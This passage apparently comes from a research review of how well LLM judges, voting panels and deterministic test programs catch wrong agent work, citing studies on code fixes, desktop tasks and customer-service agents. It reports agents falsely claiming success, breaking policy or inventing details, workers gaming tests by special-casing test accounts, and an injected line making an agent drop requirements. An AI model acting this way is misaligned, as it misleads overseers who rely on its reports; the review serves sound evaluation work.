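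The three frontier judges rarely erred, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, they were equivalent to only 1.37 independent votes, and their majority was right 68.0% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Agreement between current models from three companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent judges.

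A low average correlation can also hide a few judges who regularly fail together and decide close votes. On 104 of the 319 RewardBench pairs that the majority of the ten-judge panel got wrong, removing one cluster of judges with similar errors would have produced a correct majority.

### Votes on code and on agent runs

Both studies concern language inference and preferences between answers. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) examines a task closer to the login fix. Seven models judged 3,241 solutions to short programming problems without running them, and their verdicts were checked against full test suites. The panel was worth 2.61 votes. Its majority was right on 82.4% of solutions, compared with 87.2% for the best judge, GLM-5-Turbo, and 80.4% for accepting every solution. Shu's published rates imply that the majority accepted about 42% of the wrong code and rejected about 12% of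 the right code.

In one case, a solution used a correct short formula to count the numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. One judge derived a different formula, and the panel rejected the solution four to three. The vote gave the three judges who had checked the formula correctly no more weight than the four who hadn't.

Jain and colleagues tested 14 models on a task where most judges were worse than chance on bad work. The models had to decide whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but also over 75% of the invalid feedback:

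| Rule | Invalid feedback accepted | Valid feedback rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | 80.8% | not reported |
| **Any four of the 14 can veto** | 69.1% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro alone** | 46.5% | 16.2% |

A four-vote veto helped, but a single strict judge rejected more invalid feedback than all 14 judges did together under either voting rule. Jain and colleagues chose four votes by testing different thresholds against human labels, so a team without such labels couldn't be sure of picking the right threshold.

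Tests of voting on whole agent tasks are scarce. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team had models judge 272 recorded runs of agents using desktop software, which people had labelled as 139 successes and 133 failures. The judges were two open-weight models, GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and GLM-4.5V also judged with a second, more lenient prompt. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

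| Gate | Failed runs accepted (of 133) | Successful runs rejected (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
| **GLM, strict prompt** | 22 (16.5%) | 32 (23.0%) |
| **GLM, lenient prompt** | 39 (29.3%) | 10 (7.2%) |
| **GLM twice, strict prompt, both must accept** | 17 (12.8%) | 48 (34.5%) |
| **GLM and Qwen, strict prompt, both must accept** | 9 (6.8%) | 57 (41.0%) |
| **Majority of GLM strict, GLM lenient and Qwen strict** | 27 (20.3%) | 19 (13.7%) |
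| **The same three, all must accept** | 9 (6.8%) | 60 (43.2%) |

The three-way majority was right on 226 runs and the lenient GLM judge alone on 223, so the vote barely improved accuracy. Requiring GLM and Qwen to agree cut false acceptances by more than half, but the gate then rejected two in five successful runs. Requiring the third judge to agree as well prevented no further false acceptances.

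The counts also imply a correlation between GLM's and Qwen's errors of roughly 0.26 on failed runs and 0.30 on successful ones, below Kohli's 0.39 but well above zero. These are 2025 models that judged from screenshots, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that stronger judges may share more of their errors.

### Using a split vote

Disagreement among evaluators can still help identify cases that need another check. In Shu's study, the majority was wrong on 38% of the solutions that split the panel four to three, but on only 14% of the others. In Kohli's study, the majority's accuracy was 90.9% on unanimous items and 63.1% on the rest.

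The Youtu-Agent Team proposes giving a verdict only when all the judges agree. Its three judges agreed on 178 of 272 runs, and 15 of those verdicts (8.4%) were wrong. A gate could send the other 94 runs to a person, but it would still act on the 15 wrong verdicts. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents handle risk, reports a better result: unanimous panels matched the reference label on 84 of 86 items. That figure is too high if the panel's own votes influenced the labels.

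Shu also tried settling close votes with a program that ran a fifth of each problem's tests and could overturn a four-to-three majority. This raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, with the program run on only 16.2% of solutions. Changing one vote can reverse only a four-to-three majority, so running the program on the other solutions would have made no difference. The tests came from the same suite that defined the right answer, so the result overstates how well an independent check would do.

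### Asking the same model again

Asking one evaluator three times is a cheaper way to get three votes. This helps with random variation, since the same model can return different verdicts on identical material. Some of this variation comes from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that verdicts still changed when four models repeated the same comparisons ten times.

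The amount of variation depends on the judge and the task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times with two small, older models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a newer judge on whether an agent that had reviewed only part of its material admitted this in its report.

| Judge | Task | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ayyagari)** | Comparing two answers, temperature zero | 0.13% of verdicts flipped |
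| **Gemini 2.5 Pro (Ayyagari)** | The same | 4.9% flipped |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Ayyagari)** | The same | 5–10% flipped |
| **GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (Yagubyan)** | Comparing closely matched answers, temperature one | 13.6% differed from the judge's most common verdict |
| **GLM-4.5V (*CUARewardBench*)** | Whether a desktop task succeeded | Two runs differed on about 15% of cases |
| **Claude Opus 4.8 (*Quantifying Overclaiming*)** | Whether an agent admitted a gap | Eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of cases |

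The measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The average also hides large differences between cases. On over a quarter of Yagubyan's questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, while on others all the verdicts agreed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that, for two models chosen because they were closely matched, 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun.

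Taking a majority vote across repeated runs of the same evaluator moves the result towards the verdict it usually gives on that case. If the evaluator accepts a faulty fix in 30% of independent runs, a majority of three accepts it 21.6% of the time. If it accepts another faulty fix in 70% of runs, the majority accepts that one 78.4% of the time. Adding more votes doesn't help if the evaluator always overlooks the flaw.

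Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 votes, on average, to recover a judge's 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. That many votes make the verdict repeatable, but the 50-vote verdict may itself be wrong.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly a single model's errors are correlated across repeated votes. On a difficult set of answer pairs, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models, even though the researchers raised the temperature to encourage variety. Five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.34 at 0.68.

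The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence about voting, because the model was no better than a coin flip with a single vote. The correlations are stronger evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang used them to predict the accuracy of every repeated-vote panel to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

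On the desktop agent tasks, GLM's errors in its two runs had a correlation of about 0.65 on failed tasks and 0.5 on successful ones, roughly twice the correlation between GLM's errors and Qwen's. A vote from another model therefore adds more than a second vote from the same model. This fits Song's finding that a mixed pair of reviewers caught more planted errors than two sessions of Claude.

### The case for a panel

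Panels of language models became popular partly because of a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues. According to Kohli, it found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's panels did no better than their best member, but the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge. A panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one:

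| Study | Average judge | Majority | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kohli, language inference (MNLI)** | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| **Shu, short programs** | 73.7% | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| ***CUARewardBench*, desktop tasks** | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

The average improves because the majority outvotes mistakes that only one judge makes. But when a panel has one strong judge and several weaker ones, the majority also outvotes some of the strong judge's correct verdicts. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

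To rely on a single judge, a team has to know which one is best, and Kohli and Shu both used the right answers to find out. Without a labelled sample of its own tasks, a team that picks one model may pick a bad one, and a panel protects against that. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models judged the same set of assertions about answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. A majority vote of the three reduces the influence of any one model's strictness, but it doesn't show which standard is right.

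Varying the prompt may also help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested groups of judges that rated the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Groups that varied both the model and settings such as the prompt had less bias than groups of the same size that varied only the model.

For the login fix, the maintainer could label 50 or 100 past fixes as right or wrong and run each candidate evaluator on them. If one is clearly better, it can judge alone, and the maintainer can spend the money for two more votes on further tests. If the sample is too small to show which is best, a panel is the safer choice.

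### When voters see each other's verdicts

The calculations so far assume that each evaluator decides before seeing the others' verdicts. If the second and third evaluators copy the first one's verdict, the three votes contain no more information than one. In the worked example, the panel's false acceptance rate would then be 20% under every voting rule.

Partial deference causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Brown and colleagues found that a single unsupported sentence made their evaluators abandon many correct verdicts. If panel members vote in turn and read the earlier votes first, they could therefore all agree because the first voter was confident, and the log would look the same as if three evaluators had judged separately.

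Discussion can still improve a verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Judging alone, the small Qwen3-4B model was right on 61.7% of the answer pairs, and the much stronger GLM-5.1 was right on 90.0%. After the two debated, their final verdicts were right on 89.7%, so the debate may only have led the weaker judge to adopt the stronger one's view. The researchers call the result suggestive because their program replaced unreadable answers with default verdicts and didn't record how often it did so.

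A gate can keep the benefits of discussion by recording every evaluator's verdict before the evidence is shared. If one evaluator finds that a blank password still works, the others can try it themselves, and the gate should act on the result regardless of the first vote.

Rewards can also make votes less independent. In the scheme described in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, evaluators that side with the majority share a payment. An evaluator that notices an unusual flaw but expects the others to miss it then has a reason not to report it.

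## LLM evaluators measured against deterministic checks

Adding votes does little to correct errors that all the evaluators share. A program that reads a database or a saved file makes different mistakes, because it doesn't interpret screenshots or the worker's account of what happened. In most direct comparisons, the program is right more often than the LLM evaluator. This advantage in accuracy is smaller when the evaluator can inspect the same evidence, and can disappear when a model wrote the program and nobody debugged it.

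### A screen that looks right

OpenComputer is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task comes with about seven small programs that query the application or read its files. Wei and colleagues compared these programs and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. The judge read the worker's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and scored a checklist from screenshots of those steps. It could ask for more screenshots but couldn't open files.

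| | Runs on which it matched people | Checklist items on which it matched people |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs** | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| **LLM judge** | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The deterministic checks score 5 points higher than the LLM evaluators on individual items and 15 points higher on whole runs. A run passes only if every item passes, so misjudging one item can reverse the verdict on the whole run.

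In a typical error that the evaluator missed, the worker was supposed to enter "alpha" in one spreadsheet cell and "beta" in the next, but typed both words into the first. The sheet looks almost the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the second one empty. In another case, the decisive evidence was a missing output file and an error message in a terminal, and a screenshot shows only part of the terminal's log. An evaluator that could open the workbook or list the files might have caught both errors, so the comparison partly reflects what information each method had.

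Wei and colleagues had also repaired the programs. They ran 450 separate calibration tasks and had a language model judge the results. In 76 runs, they traced a disagreement between the model and the program to a fault in the program, and their system fixed the program in 68 of those runs. One program, for example, failed a run in which the worker had tagged every picture correctly, because the program looked for the photo tags in the wrong database.

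On the 120 runs that people judged, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with the human judgments from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs matched people on about 102 runs, 7 more than the LLM judge, and a lead that small could be chance. After the repairs, the lead was 18 runs, which is too large to be chance. Most of that lead came from repairs that relied on a language model's verdicts, so an evaluator can help find faults in a program even when it is less accurate than the program.

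The calibration tasks were separate from the 120 runs, which guards against tuning the programs to the test. But Wei and colleagues also applied the repair procedure to randomly chosen tasks in the finished benchmark, and they don't state whether these included any tasks from the 120 runs. They had also left out tasks that programs couldn't fully verify, so the comparison covers only work suited to programs.

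### The same inputs for a program and a model

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a program and an LLM checker the same inputs. They generated requests on matters such as IT access and finance approval for a team of agents to handle. The first agent reads the request and records each mandatory requirement as a quotation and a formula, for instance that two settings together must not exceed a limit. Other agents propose values for the settings, and a last agent combines the values into a decision.

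A program then evaluates the formulas on that decision. A language model receives the same list and decision and gives its own verdict, which the system records but doesn't act on. Because the researchers generated the requests, they know which decisions break a requirement.

When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, filled every role, 61 decisions made under attack broke a requirement. The program caught 48 of them and the LLM checker caught 36, for false acceptance rates of 21% and 41%. Of 28 decisions that met every requirement, the program wrongly rejected 12 fewer than the LLM checker did, so its false rejection rate was 42.9 percentage points lower.

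The program missed bad decisions because of errors in the list of requirements. The first agent had sometimes written a formula wrongly or left out a requirement, and the program applied the list as written. When Chen and colleagues supplied correct formulas, no bad decision got through. When they added a line to the request telling the first agent to drop or alter a requirement, the share of runs that ended in a bad decision rose from 14.6% to 37.5%. A gate in which a model turns the bug report into tests has the same weakness, so the maintainer should read the tests before the worker starts.

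The evidence that the program outperforms the LLM checker comes only from this one small model, which ran with its reasoning switched off. The researchers also tried gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, but these broke requirements too rarely for a comparison, with 4 and 11 bad decisions respectively. With gpt-oss-20b and no attack, the program may have made results worse. Bad decisions went through in 4 of 36 runs with the formulas and the program, compared with 1 of 36 with an ordinary structured handoff and no check.

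### False success in 11,755 runs

Advani studied how often agents falsely claim success and whether LLM judges notice. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, by eight model families, and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs by searching the agent's last message for claims such as "has been processed" and admissions such as "I'm unable to". A person who labelled 200 of these runs agreed with the search results on 91.5% of them.

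| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| **tau2-bench, airline** | 393 | 45% |
| **tau2-bench, retail** | 895 | 47% |
| **tau2-bench, telecom** | 442 | 3% |
| **AppWorld** | 1,879 | 75.8% |

On tau2-bench, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The AppWorld figure covers only failed runs in which the agent reported success or failure, and those runs come from two agent designs that sometimes admit failure. Advani left out two other designs because they report success whenever they finish.

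The tau2-bench labels show that the agent announced a completed action and that the final state was wrong, but not that the announced action was the missing one. An agent that truthfully reported issuing a refund but forgot to change the seat would also count as a false success.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. In 79% of the failures there, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person. The customer's ability to check may have made agents more honest, which would be good news for completion gates. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain has this feature, and it had just 15 false successes.

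To test the judges, Advani used about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from tau2-bench. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was. Their AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, were:

| Judge | Full transcript | Last message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
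| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

Three other prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, produced no score above 0.61.

Advani also trained simple text classifiers that learn which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. The classifiers scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks absent from their training data. On AppWorld, where they used the sequence of app calls instead of the agent's words, the best scored 0.95.

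### How far the false-success results go

The judges' low scores on tau2-bench deserve weight because a careful reader could often have checked the agent's tool calls in the transcript against the expected actions in the added specification. But the judges were older models without tools. The standard instruction also told them to return only a verdict and a confidence, so models without built-in reasoning could not work through the evidence first.

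The AppWorld test provides little evidence about completion gates because it contained no real successes. Advani gave the judges 100 false successes and 100 runs in which the agent had admitted failure, and asked whether the task was complete. The right answer was always no. A perfect judge that answered no with equal confidence every time would score exactly 0.5, so the best judge's score of 0.54 doesn't show that it judged completion poorly.

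The classifiers' score of 0.95 has the same problem. It measures how well they distinguish agents that wrongly reported success from agents that admitted failure, and a gate can make that distinction from the agent's own status report.

Advani's estimate of the savings in human review doesn't hold up either. If people review the 10% of tau2-bench runs with the highest scores, the classifier reportedly finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the published figures:

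share = (fraction reviewed × precision) / recall.

The implied share of runs that were false successes is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge, so the two were evidently tested on different mixes of runs. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that reviews 10% of runs can find only about 22% of them. The classifier's reported four- to eightfold advantage therefore comes mostly from the difference in test sets. The AUROC comparison avoids this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes. On the judges' test set, the classifier's AUROC was 0.834.

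Advani argues that the judges fail because they reward confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended in a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended in an admission of failure. But such an admission is good evidence of failure, so a sensible judge should produce some gap. Removing the last message also changed little, as the table shows, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

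A small experiment gives better evidence that confident language misleads judges. GPT-4o rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident claims and left the rest of each run unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 such runs, so confident language explains only part of their low scores.

The classifiers need labelled runs from the setting where they will be used. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their scores fell to 0.66–0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.79–0.83. A maintainer with few labelled fixes would gain little from such a classifier, and it could fail on a new worker with a different writing style.

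### Newer judges

Current models do better at this job. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs of web, phone and desktop tasks. Three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read the worker's reasoning and actions and saw the last five screenshots, but had no tools. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of runs the annotators disagreed on.

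| Judge | False acceptance, all runs | False rejection, all runs | False acceptance, hard runs | False rejection, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |

GPT-4o, one of Advani's judges, accepted nearly three times as much wrong work as Claude Opus 4.8. Results from 2024 models can therefore make evaluators look worse than they now are.

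Across the 27 judges, accepting an incomplete task still made up two-thirds of all errors. When Sun and colleagues removed the worker's written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing the selection of screenshots made little difference. This fits Advani's view that judges rely on the worker's account. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the account, so it is also useful evidence.

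Some recent LLM judges are too strict. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged 80 computer-use tasks, each of which an agent had attempted three times. It passed none of the 60 tasks that human graders failed, but it also failed 5 of the 20 that they passed. A task passed only if one attempt met every item of a rubric, which may have made the judge stricter. In *D3-Gym* (2026), GPT-5.2 disagreed with a human annotator on 4 of 52 outputs from data-analysis tasks, and in all four cases it rejected good work.

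These samples are small. If a judge makes no false acceptances in 60 cases, its true false-acceptance rate could still be about 5%. But the results show that LLM judges aren't always lenient.

A stronger model alone may not be enough. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares judges using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

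where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of runs, a newly designed LLM verifier reached 0.64 against human labels, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for two older designs. Upgrading the older designs to GPT-5.2 brought only a modest improvement.

### Evaluators with tools and programs written by models

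A team without a ready-made test could have a model write a checking program or let an evaluator investigate the result. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared both options with a judge that only reads the supplied record. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model below the frontier, and were tested on live phone tasks (AndroidWorld) and desktop tasks (OSWorld). Each benchmark's official program supplied the right answers.

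| | False acceptance, phone | False rejection, phone | False acceptance, desktop | False rejection, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge without tools** | 15.4% | 30.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| **Program written by the model** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| **VeriCUA, an evaluator with tools** | 7.7% | 12.1% | 13.9% | 28.7% |

The model-written program accepted about as much wrong work as the judge without tools. A program can give consistent results that are wrong, and this one hadn't been tested and repaired as OpenComputer's programs had.

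VeriCUA roughly halved false acceptances, partly because it could decline to give a verdict. It declined on 18% of the phone tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks, and the study counts these as rejections. When it did give a verdict, it agreed with the official program on 95.1% of the phone tasks and 88.7% of the desktop tasks. A comparison that uses a frontier model with tools, an established test suite and human verdicts on the same agent runs would be more informative, but a limited search found none.

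The quality of a model-written program also depends on the software around the model. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had one model, GLM-5.2, write checking programs in eight agent harnesses. On tau2-bench, the programs' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from a κ of 0.16 to 0.79. The best harness gave the model a description of the evidence its program would receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and principles for writing checks. On Terminal-Bench, this harness reached a κ of only 0.47.

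When the harnesses in Veritas delivered a working program, the program's mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work. Model-written tests in Yan and colleagues' system made the opposite mistake, accepting 58% of wrong work. A team can't assume which way a generated check will err, so it has to try the check on work already known to be right or wrong.

### When the program defines the right answer

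In the tau2-bench and VeriCUA comparisons, an official program determines which runs succeeded, so an evaluator can at best match that program.

Suppose 60 of 100 runs are right, and the official program wrongly fails 6 of them but makes no other mistake. A perfect evaluator accepts all 60. The study counts 46 runs as wrong, including those 6, and reports a false acceptance rate of 6/46, or 13%, which is close to VeriCUA's 13.9% on desktop tasks. The published rate alone can't show how many errors came from the evaluator and how many from the official program.

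The possible distortion has a limit. If the program is wrong on a share *d* of runs, then

|true accuracy − measured accuracy| ≤ *d*.

When the checking program gets a verdict wrong, an evaluator that makes the same mistake is marked correct and one that doesn't is marked wrong. Classifiers like Advani's learn from the program's verdicts, so they can also learn its systematic mistakes and score well by repeating them.

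In a pilot study for OSReward, the best LLM judges disagreed with the checking programs of existing benchmarks on about a quarter of verdicts for desktop tasks. They disagreed with people on only about a tenth of OSReward's own runs. The two sets contain different tasks, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure how often the programs were wrong, but it gives some reason to doubt that the judges were wrong every time they disagreed with the programs.

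When an LLM judge and a deterministic check disagree, it takes an independent standard to settle which is right. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a program and an LLM judge each assessed whether the tool results supported the answers in 1,917 runs. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but both rejected most answers, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 75%, and κ was only 0.09. No person labelled the answers, so nobody knows which of the two was more often right.

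A program can also get a perfect score because of how the test was designed. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes 24 evidence files, each with one of four kinds of planted defect. The system's existing deterministic gate passed all 24 because its rules didn't cover those defects. A second program, written for those four kinds, rejected all 24 and accepted six clean files. Such a check is worth writing once a team knows about a defect, but its perfect score doesn't predict how it will handle a new kind of defect.

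A fair comparison of LLM evaluators and deterministic checks needs a standard independent of both. Wei and colleagues used human judgments, and Chen and colleagues used requirements they had built into the requests. In Veritas, Zhang and colleagues tested the official programs before relying on them, for instance by confirming that the programs accepted a reference solution, and then discarded wrong work that the official program had accepted. Discarding this work makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases where a better checker could have outperformed the official one.

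All these comparisons concern requirements that code can check. In a gate, an evaluator mainly judges requirements that code can't check, and a good record on the first kind may not carry over to the second. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow company policies, used an LLM judge for four policies that depend on the meaning of the agent's words. On 207 cases, people agreed with one another almost perfectly, while the judge's agreement with them was close to chance.

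For the login gate, the maintainer could run the tests and the evaluator on past fixes and personally examine every case where they disagree. The maintainer should also examine a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have missed the same flaw.

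## What deterministic checks get wrong

A program that checks the login fix can give the wrong result because it covers too little, because it contains an error, or because the worker passes it without doing the task.

| Fault | How it could affect the login gate | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| **The check covers too little** | The tests try an empty password but never a single space | False acceptance |
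| **The check is wrong** | A test requires an exact error message that the bug report never mentions | False rejection |
| **The worker satisfies the check without doing the task** | The new code recognises the test's user account and blocks empty passwords only there | False acceptance |

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's March 2026 study shows how much a project's tests can miss. Four active maintainers of Python projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

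The main comparison assumes that maintainers would reject any submission that failed the benchmark's tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

The correction divides each agent's acceptance rate by the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human-written patches, so an agent with 34% of its submissions accepted scores 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores stay the same. The two gaps imply these averages:

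| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Submissions that pass the tests** | 58% | 58% |
| **Submissions that maintainers accept** | 23% | 33% |
| **Share of test-passing work that maintainers reject** | 61% | 42% |
| **False acceptance rate of the tests** | 45% | 36% |

METR puts the corrected share of rejected work at roughly half. The correction is uncertain because, with only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have approved patches because they recognised them from their own projects, which would make the correction too small.

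The maintainers could reject a submission because it didn't solve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for instance verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. The false acceptance rates above therefore apply to a gate that requires code to be ready to merge, and would be lower for one that requires only that the bug be fixed. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing submissions failed to solve the issue. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

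METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. If a gate returned the maintainers' comments to the agent, it might be able to fix many of these submissions. The corrected gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person judged the pytest submissions, so that person's strictness may explain some of the difference.

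The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newest. Later models may do better, although the gap showed no sign of closing within the study. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but METR considers this weak evidence. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

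### A correct final state and a broken rule

A check of the final state also does not cover how the agent reached that state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a corrupt success if the benchmark counts it as a success but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer. Advani points out that a run cannot be both a corrupt success and a false success, because the final state is wrong in a false success.

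Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four attempts per task. To count as a clean success, a run had to meet six further conditions:

- The agent's actions followed company policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it said it had done.
- The prices, dates and other data it reported came from the system.
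- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

| Model and domain | Successes according to tau-bench | Clean successes | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, retail** | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| **GPT-5, airline** | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| **Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail** | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| **Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline** | 48% | 30% | 38% |
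| **Mistral-Large-3, retail** | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| **Mistral-Large-3, airline** | 40% | 9% | 78% |

GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had confirmed but never made the tool call. Mistral-Large-3 miscalculated refunds and invented flight details. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated or broke company policy.

These figures depend on GPT-5 as a judge. It read the policy, the task's correct answer and the full transcript, and decided whether each run met the six conditions. The researchers then examined all 131 airline runs that it had flagged as corrupt successes, and their percentages correspond to 124 confirmed cases. They examined only flagged runs, so they don't know how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and this check couldn't detect any violations it missed by being lenient towards them.

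The violations also vary in severity. An unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, and Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions weight violations by risk. For a gate, the 27–78% range is better read as the share of passing runs in which a reader of the transcript would find something wrong than as the share that did harm.

Programs can check some of these rules. *MANTRA* (2026) generates deterministic checks that run on the log of an agent's actions and can detect, for example, that the agent changed a record too early. None of the six models tested on its 285 tasks followed the required procedures at a very high rate. A program can check whether an agent verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund, but judging whether the agent explained the refund policy accurately usually takes an LLM evaluator or a person.

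### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many bad tests remained in SWE-bench Verified, which was supposed to be free of them. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three engineers on each task, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138:

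| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The test requires one particular implementation** | 49 | A test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so working solutions with another name fail |
| **The test covers things the task didn't ask for** | 26 | The original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them |
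| **Other** | 7 | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct code makes a task hard for every model, so such tests are concentrated among the tasks that models fail. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier.

METR's maintainers found far fewer false rejections. They reviewed 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible. With 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the issues at random. Also, OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers could notice a bad test only if it had rejected an agent's correct solution.

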